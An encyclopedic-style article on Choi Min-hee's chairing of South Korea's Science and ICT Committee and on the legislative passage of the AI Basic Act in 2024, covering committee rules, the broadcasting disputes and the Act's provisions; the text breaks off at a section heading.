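# Choi Min-hee, the Science and ICT Committee and South Korea's AI Basic Act

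## The committee, its chair and the AI bills of 2024

Choi Min-hee is a South Korean lawmaker of the Democratic Party. From June 2024 she chaired the National Assembly's Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee, which merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act, the country's general law on artificial intelligence. The law's full name is the Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Establishment of a Foundation for Trustworthiness. The Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The law firm Shin & Kim, in *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024), counted South Korea as the second jurisdiction, after the European Union, to adopt a comprehensive law on AI.

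Choi came to politics from journalism. She first entered the Assembly in 2012, on the national party list of a forerunner of today's Democratic Party, and served one four-year term. She then lost races for an Assembly seat in 2016 and for mayor in 2022, both in Namyangju, a city east of Seoul. In April 2024 she won the district of Namyangju A with 51% of the vote. On 10 June, less than two weeks after the new Assembly's term began, its members elected her chair of the committee. Korea Pro, a news and analysis service, lists her in that post for the first half of the Assembly's term, from June 2024 to 2026.

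The two main parties could not agree on who should lead the 18 standing committees, and the legal deadline passed three days before the vote, according to Daum's *Liberals select Assembly committee chairs as PPP boycott continues*. The Democratic Party, which was in opposition but held 175 of the 300 seats, took 11 chairs while the governing People Power Party boycotted the session. The 11 included the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, according to Daum's *Democratic Party takes key Assembly committee chair posts* (2024), a Korea Herald report. The People Power Party argued that this chair customarily goes to the second-largest party. Its members also stayed away from the first meeting that Choi chaired. As a result of the vote, Democratic lawmakers chaired both of the committees that any AI bill had to pass through.

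### Why AI and broadcasting share a committee

South Korea's *National Assembly Act*, in the version amended to January 2022, divides most committee work by government body, not by subject. Article 37 assigns three bodies to this committee. The Ministry of Science and ICT handles AI policy. The Korea Communications Commission, which a new commission has since replaced, regulated broadcasting. The third body is the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission. Bills on AI and broadcasting therefore went to the same members, under the same chair and on the same calendar.

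The committee has 20 members. Korea Pro lists 11 from the Democratic Party, seven from the People Power Party and one each from the smaller Rebuilding Korea Party and New Reform Party. These numbers matter because the National Assembly Act sets its thresholds as shares of the membership.

| Members needed, out of 20 | What they can do | Article |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Open a meeting | 54 |
| 5 | Demand that the committee meet | 52 |
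| 7 | Ask for a six-member coordination committee on a disputed bill | 57-2 |
| 11 present, and a majority of them in favour | Take a decision | 54 |
| 12 | Put a bill on a fast track with fixed deadlines | 85-2 |

The Democratic Party could therefore pass a bill without votes from other parties, provided all 11 of its members attended. The People Power Party had just enough members to request a coordination committee. Half of such a committee's members come from outside the largest party. It can sit for up to 90 days and needs a two-thirds vote to decide anything. So the minority could delay a bill but not defeat it.

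### What a chair can do

Under Article 49 the chair presides over the committee, keeps order and supervises its business. She also sets the agenda and meeting dates, but must first consult the "executive secretaries", the members who manage committee business for each party with at least 20 seats. In Choi's committee these were Kim Hyun for the Democratic Party and Choi Hyung-du for the People Power Party. The article gives them no veto, so a chair with a majority behind her can put an item on the agenda, and then to a vote, over the other side's objection.

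It is harder for the chair to keep an item off the agenda. The committee must meet at least twice a month, and if the chair refuses or avoids opening a meeting, a manager from another party takes her place under Article 50. A bill that nobody has scheduled also goes on the agenda automatically. For a new law, this happens at the first meeting held after 50 days have passed since the bill arrived (a 20-day waiting period plus 30 days). The chair can prevent this only by agreement with the managers.

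The Science and ICT Committee held 90 full meetings in about the first 23 months of the Assembly, against a legal minimum of 46, according to Asia Business Daily's *How Inactive Were Standing Committees Chaired by Opposition Lawmakers?* Only the Legislation and Judiciary Committee had met as often. The total does not show how many of the meetings dealt with AI.

As chair, Choi controlled the committee's agenda and could propose a hearing and preside over it, but she could not order one alone. The committee must pass a resolution to call a hearing with witnesses. For a bill that creates a new law, Article 58 requires a hearing of some kind unless the committee votes to skip it.

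Choi's formal role in a committee bill is poor evidence of her views on it. When a committee puts forward its own bill, the chair introduces it under Article 51, whoever wrote the text. When she reports a bill to the full Assembly, Article 67 forbids her to add her own opinion. Her remarks at meetings and the bill she sponsored herself are better evidence.

### From subcommittee to plenary

A lawmaker needs the backing of at least ten members to file a bill. The Speaker then refers it to the committee responsible. The full committee must hear the sponsor's explanation and a report from its expert staff, and hold a general discussion, before it may send the bill to a subcommittee. However, if the bill review subcommittee already has a related bill, the chair may send the new one straight there after consulting the managers. This shortcut is useful when lawmakers keep filing bills on the same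 subject.

The subcommittee, which has its own chair, does most of the detailed work. It reviews the text article by article, a step the committee cannot waive for a new law. When several bills cover the same subject, the committee can replace them with a single text, called a committee alternative. The subcommittee reports back and the full committee votes.

An approved bill then goes to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which checks its wording and its fit with the rest of Korean law. Since a September 2021 amendment, that committee may not go beyond this check. If it delays a bill for 60 days without good cause, the chair of the original committee can ask the Speaker to send the bill to the plenary, the meeting of the whole Assembly, as long as the managers do not object. In the plenary, members hear the chair's report, debate and vote. The bill then goes to the government, and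 the president has 15 days to veto it.

The merged AI bill passed its last three votes in a month. According to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the science committee passed it on 26 November 2024, the Legislation and Judiciary Committee on 17 December and the plenary on 26 December.

### The bill that lapsed, and the parties in 2024

Lawmakers had first tabled an AI bill of this kind in July 2020, early in the previous Assembly, and others followed. Hwawoo, a law firm, mentions a 2022 basic bill that was scrapped in *AI 컴플라이언스와 거버넌스* (2024), its briefing on AI compliance and governance. The Korea Times reported in *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* that the bill lapsed because it had not passed the floor when that Assembly ended in late May 2024. Lawmakers in the next Assembly had to file new bills.

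Before the AI bills slowed under Choi, an earlier attempt had failed while the People Power Party, rather than her Democratic Party, held the relevant chairs. Asia Business Daily's *Chairpersons of National Assembly Standing Committees, Only Jang Je-won Elected* reported that the Assembly elected the People Power Party's Jang Je-won in May 2023 to lead the science committee for the Assembly's final year. The same party also held the Legislation and Judiciary chair.

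By September 2024, when the committee held its first public hearing on the subject, lawmakers had filed ten new AI bills. The Korea Times reported that the parties broadly agreed the country needed an AI law but differed on its main purpose. The People Power Party prioritized promoting industry, and its bills focused on development and technical support. The Democratic Party gave more weight to safety, and the opposition bills focused on trustworthiness, ethical principles and management systems. The parties differed in emphasis, so a single law could include both sets of provisions, as the eventual one does.

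People outside the parties had similar worries. Civic groups feared that a law built around promotion would neglect harms such as deepfakes, while others warned that further delay would make Korean companies less competitive. Choi's recorded contribution at the hearing was to urge members to combine the bills into one, a procedural request that does not place her on either side of the argument about promotion and safety. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), the Korean edition of the firm's note on the Act, names her among the opposition lawmakers whose bills went into the merged text.

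### What the Act contains

The AI Basic Act has 43 articles, and many of them would have suited the People Power Party's bills. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's article list (2025), Articles 13 to 25 almost entirely support the technology and the industry: standards, training data, small firms, start-ups, skilled workers, regional clusters and data centres. Article 6 requires the science minister to draw up a national plan every three years. Article 7 gives a legal basis to the National AI Committee, which the president chairs and which had begun work in September 2024. The Assembly reorganised the committee through an amendment passed in December 2025, as Shin & Kim noted in *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), and it is now the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy. Article 12 provides for an AI Safety Institute.

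The duties on companies fall mainly on two kinds of AI. Generative AI produces text, sound, images or video. High-impact AI is AI that may significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights and that operates in a sensitive area. The English translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) has ten such areas:

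- energy supply
- drinking water
- health care
- medical devices
- nuclear safety
- the use of biometric data in criminal investigations
- decisions with a large effect on a person's rights, such as hiring and lending
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public
- the assessment of school pupils

The government can add others by decree. The law imposes no duties on most other AI and exempts AI for national defence or security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. Unlike the EU's law, it bans no type of AI outright.

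According to Shin & Kim, Article 31 requires a company whose product relies on high-impact or generative AI to tell users so in advance, label generated output as such, and make clear that deepfakes are artificial. Article 32 requires providers of very large systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor for accidents and report the results to the minister. The enforcement decree and other subordinate rules determine which systems count. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives the threshold as at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, together with other criteria.

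A company must first work out whether its system counts as high-impact AI, and it may ask the minister to confirm the answer (Article 33). If the system does, Article 34 requires a plan for managing risks, a way of explaining the system (including an overview of its training data), a plan for protecting users, human oversight, and records of all this. Under the weaker Article 35, companies "must endeavor" to assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand, and public bodies are to give priority to products that have been assessed this way. Article 36 requires foreign companies above a certain size to appoint a representative in Korea.

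Article 40, the investigation clause, is the basis for enforcement. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the minister may demand data from a company or send officials to investigate if the minister discovers or suspects a breach of the labelling, safety or high-impact duties, or receives a report or complaint of one. The minister may then order the company to stop or correct the breach. If an operator offers high-impact AI without the required safeguards, the minister can order it to withdraw the AI until those safeguards are in place.

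The maximum fine is 30 million won (about US$21,000), which Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act* places in Article 43. Sources differ on what triggers a fine. Shin & Kim list three failures: not giving users advance notice, not appointing a domestic representative, and not obeying an order made after an investigation. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) adds refusing a government inspection. Shin & Kim's list fits better with *The Law of Stop*, which ties the fine to defying an order under Article 40(3). On that reading, a company that skips its risk plan or leaves a deepfake unlabelled becomes liable only if the ministry investigates and issues an order, and the company ignores it.

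## Whether broadcasting disputes held up the AI bills

Broadcasting disputes probably held up the AI bills for most of the summer of 2024, but they do not explain why South Korea still had no AI law when Choi took the chair. The committee's members had also fought over broadcasting under earlier chairs and drawn the same complaints that they were neglecting technology bills.

### Broadcasting first, June to October 2024

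The committee first met on 11 June 2024, the day after Choi's election, and no People Power Party member attended, according to The Asia Business Daily's *The Ministry of Science and ICT Faces Growing Concerns*. On 14 June it decided to review four broadcasting bills in the full committee and skip the subcommittee. On 18 June the opposition parties passed all four on their own, as The Asia Business Daily's *Broadcasting Three Acts and Korea Communications Commission Act Processed Solely by Opposition* reported. Three of the bills enlarged the boards of the public broadcasters KBS, MBC and EBS and gave seats to outside bodies such as press organisations and civic groups. The fourth raised the number of members the Korea Communications Commission needs for a decision from two to four. The previous Assembly had passed the first three, but President Yoon Suk Yeol vetoed them.

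The boycott of the committee was short. Members of both parties attended its fifth meeting, on 25 June. Broadcasting divided them there too. Lee Hun-ki, a Democratic member, demanded that Kim Jang-gyeom of the People Power Party give up his committee seat. Kim was a former president of MBC and was suing over his dismissal, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Hun-ki Demands Resignation of Kim Jang-gyeom*.

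The full Assembly had passed the four bills by 30 July, according to The Korea Times' *Opposition-led National Assembly passes 4 broadcasting bills amid ruling party's boycott* (2024). On 31 July Yoon appointed Lee Jin-sook, a former MBC journalist, to head the Korea Communications Commission. The committee had held her confirmation hearing but had not adopted a report on it. The opposition objected because of allegations that she had suppressed MBC's labour union and misused a company credit card, according to The Korea Times (2024).

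On Lee's first day, she and her deputy, Kim Tae-gyu, acted as a two-member commission and chose 13 directors for KBS and the foundation that controls MBC. Within hours the Democratic Party announced that it would impeach her, according to *DP says it will impeach new chair of state broadcasting watchdog*. The opposition parties put forward a motion to impeach her on 1 August. *Opposition parties float impeachment motion against new KCC head* noted that the Constitutional Court decides such cases and normally takes three to five months. On 6 August the cabinet moved to return the four broadcasting bills to the Assembly.

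The committee spent part of August investigating the appointments. Neither Lee nor Kim attended its hearing on 9 August, and Choi complained that 16 of the 29 witnesses were absent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *野 "Broadcast Control Core President Yoon*. A third hearing followed on 21 August.

Another clash came on October 24, during the Assembly's annual audit of government agencies. An MBC employee collapsed at the session, and Kim Tae-gyu, by then the regulator's acting head, allegedly swore and spoke of "killing everyone". Choi reviewed the footage before a complaint was filed against Kim for contempt of the Assembly, according to a photo caption in The Asia Business Daily's *Science and ICT Committee Approves AI Basic Act*.

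### The critics' case

Officials at the science ministry feared from the first meeting that the committee would again push aside the AI bill and a popular plan to abolish limits on mobile phone subsidies. Both had failed in the previous Assembly, although neither divided the parties much. A senior official told The Asia Business Daily that a long deadlock could make science and technology legislation a lower priority.

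The paper also pointed to the committee's membership. The Democratic Party had given seats to many of its senior politicians to pass the broadcasting bills, and only one member with a scientific background stood out, the former astronomy researcher Hwang Jeong-ah. Before the Assembly opened, the science minister had asked a gathering of newly elected lawmakers to help pass science bills, but only three of them chose this committee.

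On 12 August Choi Su-jin, a People Power Party lawmaker, announced an amendment to the National Assembly Act that would split the committee in two, with one half for science, technology and ICT and the other for media. In support, she said the science and technology bill subcommittee had not met once since the Assembly opened. She blamed "wasteful political conflicts" over broadcasting, including the forced passage of the four bills, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Remove 'Broadcasting' from the Science and ICT Committee*.

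Ahn Cheol-soo, a People Power Party lawmaker and former software entrepreneur who had sponsored AI bills in both Assemblies, made the same complaint two years later. He said in The Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party* (2026) that broadcasting disputes had delayed the AI law, and that South Korea could have legislated before the European Union if it had moved slightly faster. He too wanted separate committees.

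The majority's speed supports the critics better than any of these statements. It passed four fiercely contested bills a week after the committee's first meeting, without any governing-party votes. The first discussion of the AI bills between the parties that The Asia Business Daily's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed* identifies was on 3 September, 12 weeks after that meeting. The boycott had not stopped the committee from working, so it cannot explain why work on AI started so late; the majority had chosen to put broadcasting first.

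### Why the majority put broadcasting first

*Cabinet passes motion to return controversial public broadcaster bills to legislature* reports that the Democratic Party said the broadcasting bills would reduce the government's influence over public broadcasters, while the People Power Party argued that they would fill the boards with liberals. The Democratic Party also faced a deadline on broadcasting, with no comparable one for the AI bills. Jung notes in *Main opposition threatens impeachment of new broadcasting regulator head* that the terms of all nine board members of the foundation that controls MBC ended in August. Whoever controlled the regulator that month would choose their successors, who would then choose MBC's president.

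Kim Hyun, the Democratic Party's manager on the committee, said in June that she expected the broadcasting bills to pass within July. She said the opposition was willing to negotiate, but that "members of the People Power Party should come to the standing committee" if they wanted to. The party had stayed away for the first two weeks. The science minister and the head of the broadcasting regulator were also absent on 18 June, when the committee had planned to question them, according to The Asia Business Daily. The minister, whose officials feared for their bills, missed a chance to argue for them.

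However, the boycott took up only two of the nine weeks between the first meeting and Choi Su-jin's announcement. Her party was back for the other seven, but the science subcommittee still did not meet.

Choi's party and its manager made these arguments. Her own recorded remarks that summer were about witnesses and appointments, and did not compare broadcasting with AI. At the hearing on 21 August, she announced that the Democratic Party would recommend its own members for the regulator, which would give each side two members. She said the party "trusts the principle of good faith of the government and ruling party", according to The Asia Business Daily's *'3rd Hearing on Broadcast Control' Held*. When the committee approved the three broadcasting laws in July 2025, under a Democratic president, she said it had done so "despite numerous twists and turns and all kinds of obstacles", The Asia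 Business Daily reported.

The majority's sense of urgency proved justified on 31 July, when two presidential appointees picked MBC's overseers on their first day, but its method was less sound. Lee Jun-seok of the small New Reform Party had warned on 18 June that Yoon would obviously veto the bills, and had urged the two sides to negotiate a version that could take effect before the August appointments. The majority pressed on, and the bills did not take effect in time to change the appointments. The committee had therefore spent its first weeks on laws that would not pass for more than a year.

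### What the dates show about the AI bills

AI bills were pending almost from the start of the new Assembly term. The Assembly numbers bills in the order they are filed, and Ahn's AI bill was the 53rd. The bill numbers appear in *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), an opinion on the AI bills by People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and three other civic groups. The same groups had published an earlier opinion on 1 July about the 543rd bill, by Jung Jeom-sik of the People Power Party, so at least two AI bills had been filed by then.

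Under the 50-day rule for new laws, a bill that reached the committee on 1 July was due on the agenda at the first meeting after 20 August. The parties' discussion on 3 September came two weeks after that date. The committee therefore turned to AI at about the time its rules required and showed no sign of wanting to do so earlier.

Choi Su-jin's evidence about the subcommittee is weaker than it looks, because the AI bills may never have been among the waiting bills she described. Her complaint concerned only the bill subcommittee for science and technology, and in the previous Assembly the committee had a second one for ICT and broadcasting. Reports of the vote on 21 November do not specify which subcommittee handled the AI bill. But according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill*, the same subcommittee voted that afternoon to abolish the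 phone subsidy law. Phone subsidies are a telecoms matter, which suggests that it was a subcommittee for ICT and broadcasting.

It is also unclear when the subcommittees formed. The Assembly had finished assigning members to committees by 29 June, according to Shin & Kim's *세종Law Focus* (2024), a weekly legislative digest. A working subcommittee with members from both parties is therefore unlikely to have existed before the end of June.

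The broadcasting disputes explain less of what happened in the autumn. The committee held its public hearing on AI on 24 September, and the October audit would have taken up time under any chair. Lawmakers were apparently still writing AI bills. The civic groups counted 11 pending on 31 October, but the bill the subcommittee passed three weeks later merged 19. Eight of the merged bills, including Choi's own, are missing from the groups' list. The groups may have overlooked some, but it is hard to argue that a finished set of bills was waiting while the committee fought over MBC.

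The policy chiefs of the two parties agreed on the AI law on 13 November, and the subcommittee approved the merged text on 21 November. The full committee had spent the previous three days on a confirmation hearing for the nominee to head KBS, but this latest broadcasting fight did not slow the bill once the parties had a deal. This suggests that the lack of a deal between them had been the main constraint that autumn.

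In November, broadcasting disputes may have distracted lawmakers from the AI bill more than they delayed it. The Asia Business Daily reported that some lawmakers' offices could prepare for the subcommittee only overnight, after the KBS hearing had ended. One aide told the paper that political conflict over broadcasting had sidelined policy. Critics later called the drafting hasty, and the crowded calendar is part of the reason.

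Ahn's claim about the European Union is wrong, at least for 2024. The EU finalised its AI Act in May of that year, before the new Assembly had met, so the committee under Choi could not have put South Korea first. Ahn's regret could only apply to the previous Assembly, and a member of his own party chaired the science committee for that Assembly's last year.

### The same complaint under other chairs

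In June 2021 the parties' positions were reversed, with the Democratic Party in government and the People Power Party in opposition. They were arguing over TBS, a Seoul broadcaster that the People Power Party accused of bias and of overpaying a presenter. The People Power Party wanted the committee to request an official audit of TBS. The Democratic Party refused, calling it a matter for the city council, and People Power Party members were expected to miss that day's meeting.

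In *Branded as the 'Perennial Last Place'*, Cha described a committee that had 314 bills pending and had processed 69, one of the lowest totals in the Assembly. The ministry's list of urgent bills that day included a Digital Inclusion Act. The committee passed a bill of that name only in November 2024, on the same day as the AI bill.

The pattern continued in 2022. Park's *Ruling and Opposition Parties Clash at the Legislative Subcommittee* reported that the ICT and broadcasting subcommittee formed in August but did not meet until 24 November. Five days later, the Democratic Party passed an earlier set of broadcasting bills through the subcommittee on its own while the People Power Party walked out, according to the reporter Lee Myunghwan.

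Yet an AI bill combining seven proposals cleared a subcommittee in February 2023, less than three months after the walkout, according to Legal 500's *TMT*. In April 2024 the ministry was still pushing for the bill to pass, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations*, but it lapsed at the end of May.

Fifteen months passed between that bill's subcommittee approval and its end, while its successor took about six and a half months from the committee's first meeting under Choi to the final vote in the Assembly. Broadcasting disputes had not kept the earlier bill from clearing the subcommittee, and part of its trouble was its content. Civic groups objected to a provision that would have let companies release AI first and face regulation later, and the previous Assembly deleted that provision. Disputes over substance could therefore delay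 an AI law even without a dispute over MBC.

The comparison weakens the case against Choi personally but strengthens the case for splitting the committee. Both parties used its meetings to fight over broadcasting, whichever was in government, and technology bills were delayed each time. Choi's narrower share of the responsibility is that, as chair in the summer of 2024, she had the main say over the agenda and presided while the majority put broadcasting first.

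A dispute about Choi herself disrupted the committee's audit in October 2025. By then the AI Basic Act had been law for most of a year, so the disruption could not have delayed its passage. Policy work continued during the audit, according to Jeong Jong-o's column for the news site iNews24, *AI미래기획수석은 'AI 수석'만이 아니다* (2026). For example, Lee Hae-min of the Rebuilding Korea Party questioned officials about how to monitor spending on the government's AI programme.

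The conflict has continued since Choi's term ended, and the committee still handles both AI and broadcasting. In July 2026 the People Power Party boycotted committees again over the allocation of chairs, and the Democratic Party chose the science committee's manager without it, Seoul Shinmun reported in *‘반쪽 국회’ 현실화… 與 상임위 간사 단독 선임·野 ‘보이콧’ 맞불* (2026). Lee Jin-sook, the former head of the regulator, is now a People Power Party lawmaker and sits on the committee that once questioned her. On 8 September the committee's Democratic majority, under a new chair, Song Gi-heon, passed a resolution urging her not to speak or vote on matters that concern her. The People Power Party members walked out before the vote, according to Seo's *과방위, '이진숙 본인 안건 회피' 결의안 의결…국민의힘 퇴장* (2026).

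## How nineteen bills became one Act

Most of the 19 bills shared their main provisions, whichever party had filed them, so combining them was fairly easy. Once the two parties' leaders agreed to pass a law, the committee could put one together quickly. The charge of haste is strongest for the parts of the final text that went beyond the bills, especially the investigation clause, which the science ministry added on the day the subcommittee voted.

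### The hearing of 24 September

Three weeks after members of both parties first discussed the AI bills, the committee heard outside experts on those bills and on digital inclusion bills at the same session. Bae Kyung-hoon, who led LG's AI research institute, wanted minimal standards that the Assembly could refine as public debate went on, according to The Korea Times. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, said the law should contain only the basic principles that apply in every sector and leave detailed rules to each field. Yoo Seung-ik, a deputy director at People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (PSPD), a civic group, stressed that the law would need effective enforcement.

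A short law had practical appeal because several ministries were pursuing their own AI policies and companies had no common guidelines. But a short law is hard to enforce, since a company can dispute whether it has broken a loosely defined duty. The Act leaves much of the detail to the enforcement decree, as Bae and Choi Kyung-jin would have preferred, and it gained an enforcement power very late.

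Choi Min-hee's call for a single bill amounted to asking for the usual committee alternative, and it left open what that bill should contain.

### What the bills had in common

Five weeks later, on 31 October, PSPD and three other civic groups published an article-by-article opinion on the 11 AI bills then pending. The opinion is critical, but its comparison of the bills also shows how much the parties already agreed on. Eight of the 11, three from the People Power Party and five from the opposition, imposed nearly the same duties on companies with high-risk AI. The Act's list of duties closely follows the one in the bill by Jung Jeom-sik of the People Power Party, and its title adds little more than the word "Basic" to the title of Jung's bill.

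The table sets the groups' comparison beside Shin & Kim's summary of the Act.

| Provision | Among the 11 bills of October 2024 | In the Act |
|---|---|---|
| National AI committee under the president | 5 bills (5 others put it under the prime minister) | Article 7 |
| AI Safety Institute | 2 bills, both from the People Power Party | Article 12 |
| Notices and labels for generative AI | 6 bills | Article 31 |
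| Risk plans, explanations and human oversight for high-risk AI | 8 bills | Article 34 |
| Assessment of effects on people's rights, encouraged but not required | 1 bill, from the Democratic Party | Article 35 |
| Ban on some types of AI | 1 bill, from the Democratic Party | Left out |

The groups objected to much of this common ground. They thought the bills' definition of AI was so broad that it covered ordinary software, and that the definitions of "operator" and "user" were too vague to show who was responsible. A hospital using a diagnostic system built by a company, for example, could be either. They wanted the list of high-risk uses to include emotion recognition, education, immigration and elections. They also asked for mandatory impact assessments, a right for people harmed by AI to complain, and a regulator independent of the science ministry, which they considered too close to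 the industry.

Two of their complaints matter most for what happened in November. They wanted the law itself to ban the most dangerous kinds of AI, as the EU's does. Only the bill by Kwon Chil-seung of the Democratic Party had a ban, but it left the government to decide by decree what to prohibit and wrote broad exceptions into the law.

The groups also complained that none of the bills punished companies for neglecting their duties on high-risk AI. Three would have let the science minister recommend compliance, which the groups considered too weak. By their account, the ministry answered that penalties needed a social consensus first. The groups asked why the other provisions did not need one, and saw no reason to rush through a law that would do little about high-risk AI.

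### Choi's own bill

Choi filed her bill on 14 November 2024 with ten co-sponsors, according to Shin & Kim's legislative digest for that week. Its title translates roughly as the Bill on Fostering the AI Industry and Establishing a Foundation for Trust. Its stated rationale was that AI policy was scattered across ministries and programmes, which made a comprehensive policy difficult. The bill would provide a legal basis for supporting AI technology and the industry, and measures to make AI trustworthy. Its declared aims were to promote the industry and improve people's quality of life.

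Both parts, support for industry and measures for trust, are in the Act, but they were also in most of the other bills, so the overlap is not evidence that Choi shaped the final text. The bill is more useful as a guide to her position. It gave at least as much weight to industry as to safety, although her party had a reputation for putting safety first. She was not unusual in this by November. Three days earlier, her party colleague Chung Dong-young had filed a bill devoted to promoting the AI industry.

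Her bill came a day after the two parties had agreed on an AI law, so it can hardly have influenced that agreement. It was part of a late rush, with at least five of the 19 merged bills arriving between 11 and 18 November, the last of them three days before the subcommittee met. Choi may have used the chair's shortcut to get them to the subcommittee in time. Another AI bill, by Sung Il-jong of the People Power Party, arrived on 20 November, according to the next week's digest, and is not among the 19.

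The late bills may still have affected the wording. The 11 bills of October referred to "high-risk" AI, while the Act uses "high-impact". That term appears in the bill that Lee Hae-min of the Rebuilding Korea Party filed on 11 November.

### From the party deal to the committee vote

Other people made most of the decisions that followed. Choi's largest formal role was in the full committee's vote, after the text was ready.

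| Date in 2024 | Step | Who decided | Choi's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November | Agreement on an AI law | The two parties' policy chiefs | No known role |
| 21 November | Approval of the merged text | Bill review subcommittee, with a clause added by the ministry | Sponsor of one of the 19 bills |
| 26 November | Approval of the committee alternative | Full committee | Chair |
| 17 December | Check of wording and legal fit | Legislation and Judiciary Committee | No known role |
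| 26 December | Final passage | Full Assembly | No known role beyond the chair's formal duties |

The Asia Business Daily reported that the subcommittee met at 10 a.m. on 21 November and dealt with the AI bill, the Digital Inclusion Act and the repeal of the phone subsidy law in five hours. The subcommittee left any ban on particular kinds of AI out of the AI bill because the industry feared excessive regulation, according to the paper.

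The next day, PSPD said that leaving out the ban was an abdication of the Assembly's responsibility, and doubted that one or two closed reviews had allowed enough discussion. The Asia Business Daily likewise counted only one earlier discussion between the parties, on 3 September. That count leaves out the public hearing, but the hearing took place before there was a merged text to examine.

On 26 November the full committee unanimously approved the bill, according to the law firm Yulchon in *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The vote turned the subcommittee's text into a committee alternative, which Choi, as chair, was then responsible for introducing.

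### How the investigation clause got in

Article 40 lets ministry officials enter an AI company's offices and examine its books and documents. The ministry added it on 21 November, the day of the subcommittee meeting, and told lawmakers it was for investigating problems such as deepfake crimes. The Asia Business Daily reported that lawmakers passed it without much discussion. The subcommittee could have refused the clause or asked for more time.

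Despite the lack of debate on the AI bill, People Power Party members at the same meeting opposed new regulation in a separate bill, which added rules for phone sellers. One of them, Park Chung-kwon, complained that a plan to abolish regulations had produced stronger ones. An aide to a committee member later made a similar complaint about Article 40, telling the paper anonymously that "the state has gained the authority to arbitrarily investigate companies whenever it wants". The aide thought this contradicted the law's purpose of promoting the industry.

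The aide overstated the power, since the ministry needs some ground for an investigation. But the bar is low: a single complaint is enough.

The ministry's explanation was also too narrow. The clause covers the labelling duty, which applies to deepfakes, but it also covers the safety and high-impact duties. Lawmakers who thought it was only about deepfakes had therefore approved the means of enforcing most of the Act.

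There was a good case for such a power. Without it, companies could have ignored the Act's duties without penalty, as civic groups had warned in October. But according to those groups, the ministry was saying at the time that penalties needed a social consensus. Three weeks later it introduced a power that can lead to fines, and gave lawmakers a few hours to consider it. If the ministry had published the clause after the September hearing, companies and civic groups could have argued over its limits before the vote.

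Park Jun-tae, a People Power Party member of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, made the first open objection to the clause in the Assembly on 17 December. He said it was bad practice to include something that had not been in the original bills, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. The paper reported no reply on this point from the science minister, Yoo Sang-im. It was too late to argue about policy, which was outside that committee's remit. The clause stayed in, and any softening had to wait until the government worked out how to apply the Act.

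### The missed vote and martial law

After the science committee's vote, The Asia Business Daily expected the plenary to pass the bill as early as 28 November. Shin & Kim's digest listed a plenary session for 2 p.m. that day. The forecast was probably just too optimistic, because it left only two days for the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which still had to approve the bill and did not do so until 17 December.

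President Yoon declared martial law on 3 December, five days after the missed date, so the declaration cannot have caused the initial delay, though it may well have added to it. The Assembly voted within hours to end martial law and impeached Yoon on 14 December. The judiciary committee approved the AI bill three days later.

The bill exempted AI for defence or national security and left the president to define the exemption by decree. In the debate, Kim Yong-min, a Democratic member, said the exemption could cover almost anything. He pointed to reports that the authorities had tracked lawmakers' locations during martial law, and asked whether AI could be used in the same way. He suggested treating defence AI as high-impact. Yoo answered that the bill was a basic law and that the Assembly could pass separate legislation on defence if necessary.

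A dispute between ministries surfaced at the same meeting. Jeong Hyang-mi, who headed the culture ministry's copyright bureau, asked for a paragraph requiring developers of generative AI to disclose a list of their training data. Kim Hyun, the Democratic Party's manager on the science committee, called this "unacceptable" and said special provisions in other laws already took precedence over the bill. Yoo said that Han Duck-soo, who was leading the government after Yoon's impeachment, had settled the matter on the morning of the vote.

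### Bipartisan and rushed

The Assembly passed the Act on 26 December by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, according to *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act* in The Asia Business Daily. The Democratic Party had won 175 seats, so at least 85 of the votes in favour came from outside it. The Assembly had passed the broadcasting bills that summer over a governing-party boycott, and it had impeached the president 12 days before the AI vote. Choi Kyung-jin, who had testified in September, wrote of "overwhelming bipartisan support" in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, a year before it took effect.

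Critics compared this pace with the European Union's. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the EU took three years to finish it, including six months of talks between its institutions. The South Korean Assembly's new subcommittee approved a text less than six months after the term began. The comparison is a little unfair, because Korean lawmakers had been debating AI bills since 2020 and much of the Act came from texts they knew well.

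The charge of haste is therefore weak for the missing ban on dangerous AI but strong for Article 40. Only one of the 11 bills had included a ban, the civic groups had argued for one in public, and the industry had argued against it. Lawmakers chose to leave it out, and more time might not have changed that. Nobody outside the ministry had a real chance to examine Article 40. Lawmakers' offices were also overloaded after three days of hearings on the KBS nominee, so they were poorly placed to catch a late addition.

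The Act also won its large majority partly because it postponed some decisions. Yoo proposed legislating on defence AI later, and the enforcement decree still had to settle much of what companies would have to do. An industry official told The Asia Business Daily, in *Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'*, that there was little disagreement because the Act had "only basic content". The official added that companies would react badly if later policies turned into regulation.

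## How the Act should be carried out

Choi's known statements address which part of the government should run AI policy, but not how strictly it should enforce the AI Basic Act. They do not cover fines, the grace period, high-impact AI, labelling or the enforcement decree. She may have discussed these topics in committee without the press reporting it.

### A ministry for AI

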